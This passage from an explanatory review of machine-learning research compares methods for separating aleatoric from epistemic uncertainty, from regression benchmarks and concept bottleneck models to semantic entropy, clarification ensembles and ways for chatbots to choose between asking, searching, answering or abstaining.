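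The average rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric estimates and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic ones. The variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) and a version of SNGP did best on both. An evidential network was one of the two worst. Every method's epistemic estimate was closer to the spread of plausible functions than to the full epistemic part, which fits Jiménez and colleagues' finding that such estimates miss bias.

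Because the true quantities were known, Wizgall and colleagues could also test correlation more fairly. They subtracted the correlation between the true quantities from the correlation between the estimates and called the difference excess entanglement. The table shows excess entanglement for the full epistemic part and for the spread alone. NGBoost-NIG uses decision trees.

| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, full epistemic part | Excess, spread only |
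|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| SNGP version | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.34 | +0.15 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| NGBoost-NIG | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |

The true noise and the true spread had an average correlation of 0.42, so even accurate estimates of them would be correlated. Most of these methods produced estimates that were only slightly more correlated than that. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread.

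The contrast with ImageNet may arise because these are regression tasks, in which networks usually output a mean and a variance separately. Ensemble members can disagree about the mean without changing the predicted variance, whereas in classification both estimates come from the same probabilities. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how entangled the two estimates have to be in a good classifier.

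Low entanglement doesn't imply accuracy, since two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. The ensemble's estimates were less entangled than those of SNGP and VLGP, but its rankings were less accurate.

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on data about white wines and tested whether their epistemic estimates were higher for red ones. The best methods gave the red wine a higher estimate than an unseen white one in about 98% of pairs, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the main test. But measuring the distance from the training data worked equally well. When the researchers compared only wines at similar distances, the ensemble came first with 67%, and SNGP and VLGP fell to 55% and 53%, close to chance. The ranking of the methods on unfamiliar inputs therefore depended on how the inputs were unfamiliar, even though the quality of the methods' epistemic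 estimates on white wine hadn't changed.

Adding spectral normalisation to the networks did improve the epistemic estimates of four methods that rely on a single network's features, raising their correlation with the true epistemic part by about 0.1. A network can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal features, which leaves later layers without the information needed to identify one of them as new. Spectral normalisation counters this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its inputs. It made no difference to ensembles or dropout sampling, whose epistemic estimates come from disagreement between predictions.

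The ground truth in these tests depends on the chosen families of functions. Methods did better on families that resembled their assumptions, although the best and worst methods were the same for all three families. The tasks were also small and tabular, so the results may not carry over to large image or language models.

### Training a separate output for each kind

Some researchers give a network a separate output for each kind of uncertainty instead of splitting one second-order distribution. Two papers from overlapping teams do this with concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people understand and then use them to predict the final label. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be good food and good service, and the label might be the overall rating.

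*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a model in which five small predictors share a frozen language model. The epistemic estimate is how much the five predictors disagree about a concept. The aleatoric estimate comes from another output, trained to predict how much human annotators disagreed.

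The main test used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which annotators could mark a concept as "unknown". When the shared model was one of three smaller language models, CREDENCE's aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.79 with the share of annotators who chose "unknown". The best older method reached 0.36. The epistemic estimate's correlation with errors in the final label was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary ensemble.

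The improvement in the aleatoric estimate depends on the extra labels. Removing the output that learns from annotators lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.36. A version that learned the noise from ordinary labels reached 0.52. The epistemic estimate hardly changed in either case, which is good evidence that the two outputs work independently.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) goes further by also giving the epistemic output its own training target, the size of the model's error on each concept. The two outputs share no trainable parameters and receive different projections of the frozen model's features. An additional penalty pushes their correlation towards zero.

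They compared this model with older methods on five text datasets. In the first three, ambiguity means disagreement among annotators. The other two, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain questions, and their ambiguity comes from how often different answers appear in a large body of text. Each cell gives the ensemble's result first, then the new model's.

| Dataset | Correlation between the estimates | Aleatoric estimate with ambiguity | Epistemic estimate with errors |
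|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.79, 0.05 | 0.41, 0.74 | 0.28, 0.35 |
| HateXplain | 0.80, 0.06 | 0.34, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.33 |
| GoEmotions | 0.80, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.33 |
| MAQA* | 0.78, 0.07 | 0.25, 0.45 | 0.31, 0.38 |
| AmbigQA* | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.21, 0.42 | 0.27, 0.35 |

The correlation nearly disappeared, partly because training penalised it directly. Without the penalty, it was only 0.12 to 0.23 on CEBaB, so most of the fall on that dataset came from the separate outputs and targets. But Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty, the aleatoric estimate does not track ambiguity on GoEmotions, which has many possible labels per text.

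The aleatoric estimate improves substantially and the epistemic estimate improves modestly. The epistemic estimate's training target also isn't purely epistemic. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.5, the size of its error is 0.5 whichever label is correct. The target is therefore the same for input A, where the model has learned the true probability, and input B, where it hasn't. An output trained to predict such errors estimates something closer to total uncertainty than to epistemic uncertainty.

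The evidence that the epistemic estimate falls with more data is also weak. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the size of a training gradient for the epistemic output fell only from 0.687 to 0.646 as the training data quadrupled, and a gradient isn't an uncertainty estimate.

Repeated labels allow these models to distinguish A from B, as pairs of outcomes do, because two people who label the same scan independently will often disagree about A but rarely about B.

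### Do the separated estimates improve any decision?

Both papers divide cases into four groups by whether each estimate is high or low. They propose accepting the prediction when both are low, collecting more data when only the epistemic estimate is high, asking a person when only the aleatoric estimate is high, and declining to answer when both are high.

For MAQA*, Mukherjee and colleagues compared their model with semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's sampled answers vary in meaning. The table gives the accuracy in each group and the number of questions.

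| Epistemic, aleatoric | Proposed action | Semantic entropy | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Accept | 78% (198) | 76% (119) |
| High, low | Collect data | 61% (52) | 66% (136) |
| Low, high | Ask a person | 79% (53) | 83% (127) |
| High, high | Decline | 55% (197) | 60% (118) |

Splitting two unrelated scores at their medians always gives four groups of about equal size. The even group sizes that they count as an advantage of the new model therefore add no evidence beyond the low correlation.

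A simple decision rule would be to answer only the half of the questions with the lower epistemic estimates. Based on the figures in the table, accuracy on those questions would be about 80% with the separate outputs and 78% with semantic entropy. The new model was also more accurate overall, which could explain the whole difference.

The new model ranked errors clearly better than an ensemble. On MAQA*, it gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one in 74% of pairs, compared with 65% for the ensemble. On the most ambiguous questions, the figures were 65% and 53%. This could help in choosing which answers to check. But the model trains one output directly on its errors, and an engineer could do that without adding an aleatoric output. A fair test would compare the pair of estimates with a single trained error predictor.

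On CEBaB, CREDENCE's accuracy was 79% when both estimates were low and 86% when only the aleatoric estimate was high. The scheme sends the second group of reviews to people, even though the model does best on it. One example is the one-word review "Disappointing." Annotators can't tell whether the writer means the food or the service, but the overall rating is clearly negative. The aleatoric estimate measures ambiguity about the concepts, so someone who cares only about the rating has no reason to act on it.

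The researchers also replaced CREDENCE's predicted concepts with the correct ones, starting with the highest-scoring ones. On CEBaB, correcting the top five by aleatoric estimate raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the top five by epistemic estimate. But CEBaB has only four concepts, so correcting five should correct all of them under either ranking. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with 20 concepts, the gains were 19.1 points for the aleatoric estimate and 2.1 for the epistemic. The SST-2 result suggests that the two scores pick out different concepts, but it doesn't show that either is better than total uncertainty, because the researchers compared each score only with the other and with random choice.

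To use these methods, a hospital would need several independent readings of at least some of its scans. With those readings, it could also estimate an ordinary network's regret directly, as Paplhám and colleagues did. This works for diagnoses that several doctors can make from the same scan, but not for predicting whether a tumour will return, because each patient has only one outcome.

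## Do language models need to tell an ambiguous question from missing knowledge?

A chatbot has more ways to deal with uncertainty than a classifier does. It can ask the user what they mean, give several answers, search for information or say that it can't answer. The best choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from, so separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty looks especially valuable for chatbots.

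*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" as an example of an ambiguous question. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of missing knowledge. A language model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

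Suppose a chatbot has two answers to each question and gives each one half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit for both questions. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for admitting ignorance, 0.1 for asking the user or running a search, and 0.05 for listing both answers. The user knows which film they mean, and a search can't find that out. They don't know what the drug targets, but a search can find it.

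| Expected loss | Film question | Drug question |
|---|---|---|
| Give one answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask what the user means | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Search | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| List both answers | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Admit ignorance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The chatbot should list both actors with their films, but search for the drug's target, which gives an average loss of 0.075. A rule that depends only on how scattered the answers are must treat the two questions alike, so its average loss is at least 0.25. If a question has dozens of meanings, such as "Who is the president of this country?", a list would be too long and the chatbot should ask which country the user means.

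### How a follow-up question moves the boundary

The uncertainty in the film question seems aleatoric because more training data about films can't show which film a particular user means, but a single follow-up question can remove it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) discuss this problem in a position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. The uncertainty is aleatoric if an analyst treats the conversation so far as fixed, but epistemic if the analyst counts what the next turn could add.

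Whether uncertainty is reducible always depends on what someone can do, but in most of the earlier examples an engineer could settle this by specifying the model's inputs. Adding a gene test to the hospital's model created a new kind of input. A chatbot accepts any text both before and after a follow-up question, so specifying the kind of input doesn't settle the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. That boundary also depends on whether the user can answer. A user who heard the snake's voice in a short clip may not know which film it came from, and then asking doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

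Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study more specific kinds of uncertainty in conversations. One is underspecification, where the user has left out information or hasn't made the task clear. If $t$ is what the user might want and $x$ is the conversation so far, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(y\mid t).$$

For the film question, $P(t\mid x)$ is 0.5 for each film, and asking the user which one they mean could change it. Uncertainty in $P(y\mid t)$ would remain even if the chatbot knew which film the user meant, so the chatbot should search for the answer or admit that it doesn't know.

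They also propose research on when a chatbot should ask questions, since it drives users away if it asks too many and has to guess if it asks too few. Unlike in active learning, the aim is to solve the current user's problem, not to improve the model. Finally, they want chatbots to explain any remaining uncertainty in words, including which answers are possible and what would show which one is right. They still think aleatoric and epistemic estimates are useful for training models and choosing training data.

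Their blog post takes the same approach. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which fits neatly under either label. These proposals reject the two labels but still separate uncertainty, dividing it more finely according to what could reduce it.

### Semantic entropy

A simple way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary, but answers can differ in wording and still agree. If a model answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" equally often, the entropy over exact wordings is 1.58 bits, although all three answers mean the same thing.

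Semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, corrects for this. It samples ten answers, uses a language model or a smaller network built for the purpose to check which answers imply each other, and groups those together. It then calculates the entropy over the groups. In the Paris example, this entropy is zero. For a longer text such as a biography, the method first breaks the text into separate claims. A language model then writes questions that each claim would answer, and the method measures how much new answers to those questions vary.

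Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with most of the models from 2023, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in 79% of pairs. For entropy over exact wordings, the figure was 69%. Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes every time, as it might after learning a common misconception. It can also group answers incorrectly. For one question about a launch date, it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

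Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty over meanings. It is 1 bit for both the film question and the drug question, so a system that withheld uncertain answers would withhold its answers to both.

### Answering clarified versions of the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two cases by changing the question. One language model writes several clarified versions of it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" The model under test answers each version several times, and the method averages the resulting distributions. With $C$ for the clarification and $X$ for the original question, the entropy of the average splits into

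$$H[q(Y\mid X)]=I(Y;C\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_C\big[H[q(Y\mid X,C)]\big].$$

This is the usual entropy decomposition with clarifications in place of ensemble members, but the labels are swapped. The mutual information, which counts as epistemic in an ordinary ensemble, now measures ambiguity and counts as aleatoric. The average entropy that remains after clarification counts as epistemic, although Hou and colleagues concede that this departs from the traditional definition.

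| | Total (bits) | From ambiguity (bits) | After clarification (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drug question | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Film question, with the 2016 actor unknown | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the chatbot can correctly name the actor who voiced the snake in the 1967 film but is split between two actors for the 2016 film. It should ask which film the user means, and search only if the user means the 2016 film.

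These numbers are easier to interpret without the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The mutual information is how much a user's reply should reduce the chatbot's uncertainty, provided the clarifications reflect what users mean. The remaining uncertainty is the most that a search could then remove. The split is therefore useful for estimating the value of asking the user and the value of searching.

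Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries labeled for ambiguity. The mutual information was higher for an ambiguous question than for a clear one in 72% of pairs. Semantic entropy ranked 55% of pairs correctly, as did asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous. With the dataset's own clarifications instead of generated ones, the figure for mutual information rose to 90%, so much of the difficulty was in listing the possible meanings. These results are from 2023, and newer models may be better at listing them.

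### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) describes iterated prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues introduced in 2024 to isolate uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Researchers ask the model a question, add its answer to the prompt and ask again, then measure the mutual information between the successive answers.

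Suppose a model gives G12C and G12D equally often when first asked about the drug. If it repeats the answer already in the prompt 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If it ignores that answer, the mutual information is zero. The method assumes that a model will repeat the earlier answer when it lacks knowledge and ignore it when it has learned that several answers are valid.

The calculation is the same as for two patients with scan B, whose outcomes depend on a shared unknown. But the user's meaning can also be a shared unknown. If "Sterling Holloway" is already in the prompt, a model may reasonably infer that the conversation is about the 1967 film and repeat the name. The score would then be high even though the model knows both actors. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the method's assumptions are unrealistic,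 and cite research on how language models respond when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned.

### When several answers are right

Tomov and colleagues study questions that clarification can't resolve, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Several drugs are plausible answers, with different probabilities. Writing $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers and $p$ for the model's, they define

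$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic part is the model's actual regret under logarithmic loss. If only one answer is right, a prediction spread over several answers must have high regret. For example, a model that gives the right answer and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each has a regret of 1 bit. But if both answers are equally likely to be right, the same prediction has no regret. Tomov and colleagues use this to prove that no function of the predictive distribution can always separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

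The proof doesn't cover methods that use further questions or compare several models. But an ensemble's mutual information is its expected regret, which can differ from its actual regret. If its two members each assign probability 1 to a different answer, the mutual information is 1 bit, even when the averaged prediction matches the true distribution and the actual regret is zero.

To test real models, they built MAQA* and AmbigQA*, the question sets that Mukherjee and colleagues later used. They estimated the true answer distributions for 468 and 2,553 questions, respectively, by counting the Wikipedia mentions that support each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", 188 mentions supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They compared these datasets with TriviaQA, whose questions they treated as having one right answer each. The table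 shows how often each method correctly ranked a pair of questions by regret, where chance is 50%. The ranges cover six versions of open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
| Iterated prompting | 69–90% | 53–60% | 56–66% |
| Disagreement among three models | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |
| Small network trained on internal activations | 69–80% | 56–64% | 61–62% |

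All four methods did much worse on questions with several right answers, including iterated prompting, which was designed for them. The small network did little better, even though it was trained to predict the regret itself.

However, this definition of regret doesn't suit every user. For example, one question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and the estimated probabilities are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that answered "heat" 98% of the time, and each of the others 1% of the time, would always be right. Its epistemic uncertainty would still be 2.75 bits, because its probabilities don't match how often Wikipedia mentions each component. The results show that the methods fail to recover the distribution of answers, but they don't show that the methods would fail to warn users about wrong answers.

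In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) judge answers by whether they are acceptable. They built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one asks for any item from a list of valid answers, and one omits information that the model needs. In an example of the last type from their instructions, a question about three named football trophies becomes one about "those tournaments". The first type calls for searching or abstaining, the second for giving any valid answer, and the third for asking the user.

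They tested three open models of similar size to those in Tomov and colleagues' study. The models correctly answered 65% to 69% of the questions with a single answer and 71% to 77% of those with several valid answers. When a question lacked necessary information, the models nearly always picked an interpretation and answered it. All the uncertainty measures tracked answer quality best on the single-answer questions, and no measure was best in every case. Asking a model to state its confidence detected ambiguous questions well, especially with the larger models.

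A chatbot can give the same answer every time to an ambiguous question. If it always interprets the question as being about the 2016 film, it will always answer "Scarlett Johansson". Its semantic entropy will be zero, so splitting that entropy into parts can't reveal the ambiguity. Detecting the ambiguity requires considering other meanings of the question, as the clarification method does.

### Does knowing about ambiguity help predict errors?

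Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether information about ambiguity makes it easier to predict a language model's mistakes. They trained a small network to predict errors from six uncertainty scores, used one at a time or together. They also trained a version with one network for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and combined the two outputs according to the probability that the question was ambiguous. They either predicted this probability or took it from the dataset's labels.

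The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025. The scores measure how well the predicted errors rank answers for rejection, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and scores | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, iterated prompting | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
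| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterated prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity helped in every row, but it often helped more than the labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability contains more useful information than a yes-or-no label. The iterated-prompting result on TriviaQA suggests another explanation. The labels didn't help there at all, while the predictions raised the result from 0.204 to 0.568. The predicted probability probably contains other clues about which answers are wrong, besides whether the question is ambiguous. Once the network had all six scores, ambiguity information added at most 0.02 in this comparison. (A different design, which adjusts the predicted error by the predicted ambiguity, reached 0.813 on TriviaQA.)

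A third dataset contains yes-or-no questions, some of them with conflicting evidence. With all six scores, adding the labels raised the result from 0.499 to 0.967. But the test accepts both "yes" and "no" for the contested questions, so a label marking a question as contested also shows that either answer will count as right.

The same scoring rule affects one of their examples, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The dataset accepts both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The network predicted a 73.8% chance of error from semantic entropy alone, and 0.0% when predicted ambiguity was added. The second prediction is better if either number counts as correct. But a user who wanted one number and got the other would be misled, and a chatbot that relied on this prediction would have no reason to ask what the user meant. Identifying ambiguity can therefore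 make a chatbot either more likely or less likely to answer, depending on how its designers define an error.

### Choosing an action

A chatbot can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, identified ambiguous questions with only 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The more recent *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognised ambiguity when asked to look for it, but overwhelmingly gave direct answers in ordinary question answering. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

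Tang and colleagues choose a model's action by counting the valid answers it can give. If it can answer for both films, it should respond with a question about which one the user means. If it can answer only for the 2016 film, it should give that answer, and if it can answer for neither, it should abstain. They call the total number of valid answers "world ambiguity" and the number the model can give "model ambiguity".

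Their method, CircleClar, estimates the model's number in three steps. It asks the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each answer, it has the model write a clarified question that would lead to that answer. It then asks the model the clarified question repeatedly and keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. Both actors should pass this test. G12C and G12D should both fail if the model still splits its answers evenly between them, because the method keeps an answer only if it is clearly the most frequent.

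They measured how well the method recovered these answers on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong answers. With the open model Qwen3-30B, the method scored 46.3, compared with 24.5 for asking the model once to list the possible answers. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 49.3 and 46.9. The checking steps may matter less as models improve, because stronger models suggest fewer wrong answers.

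CircleClar was also the best method overall for choosing among answering, asking and abstaining. Giving a model the counting rule in its prompt, without the explicit estimate, was not consistently better than a general instruction to ask when a question is ambiguous. This is some evidence that an explicit estimate helps, but the test favours CircleClar because Tang and colleagues used the same counting rule to determine the correct action, and a similar check to decide which answers each model knew.

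The rule itself is also questionable. A chatbot that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong for a user who means the 1967 one. Or a chatbot may know that an older film exists but not who was in it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out meanings that a model recognises but can't answer. In such cases, the chatbot could ask which film the user means and search if necessary, or at least name the film its answer refers to.

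### Could training replace an explicit split?

In principle, a chatbot can choose well without separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. It needs only the expected losses in the first table, which a network could learn to predict from past conversations. The network would still have to distinguish the film question from the drug question, but for that it would only need to learn that asking the user helps with one and searching helps with the other.

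Tang and colleagues describe how Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) trained a model this way, using simulated future turns of a conversation to teach it when to ask and when to answer. Simulating replies is a direct way to estimate the value of asking. Asking helps with the film question because different replies lead to different answers, but not with the drug question, where no likely reply would change the answer. The calculation resembles forecasting the benefit of a new label, and it doesn't require deciding whether uncertainty about the user's intention is aleatoric or epistemic.

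Kirchhof and colleagues accept that ordinary training on past conversations could mostly solve the problem where conversations are standardised, as in some customer service. But they warn that a model might learn to ask questions out of habit, including ones the user has already answered. Like a classifier that outputs only the most likely class, a model trained only to pick the best action can't adapt when the consequences of its actions change. A model that predicts how likely each action is to lead to a right answer avoids this problem.

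The evidence doesn't yet show whether such training works better than an explicit split. Tang and colleagues compared their method with prompted models, not with models trained to choose. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on language models' uncertainty still uses single questions and answers. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable test, in which a simulated user has a hidden intention and can reply to a follow-up question. The researchers judge the chatbot's final answer against that intention. A fair comparison would use such conversations to test a model trained to choose against one that uses an explicit split, with the same underlying model and the same penalties for asking and searching.

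The training data would also have to cover both kinds of problem. Users who meant the 1967 film can often tell that an answer about the 2016 film is wrong, but someone who asks what sotorasib targets usually doesn't know whether G12C or G12D is correct, so training on user ratings could reward confident guesses. Teaching a model when to search or answer "I don't know" therefore requires someone to check its answers against a reliable source.
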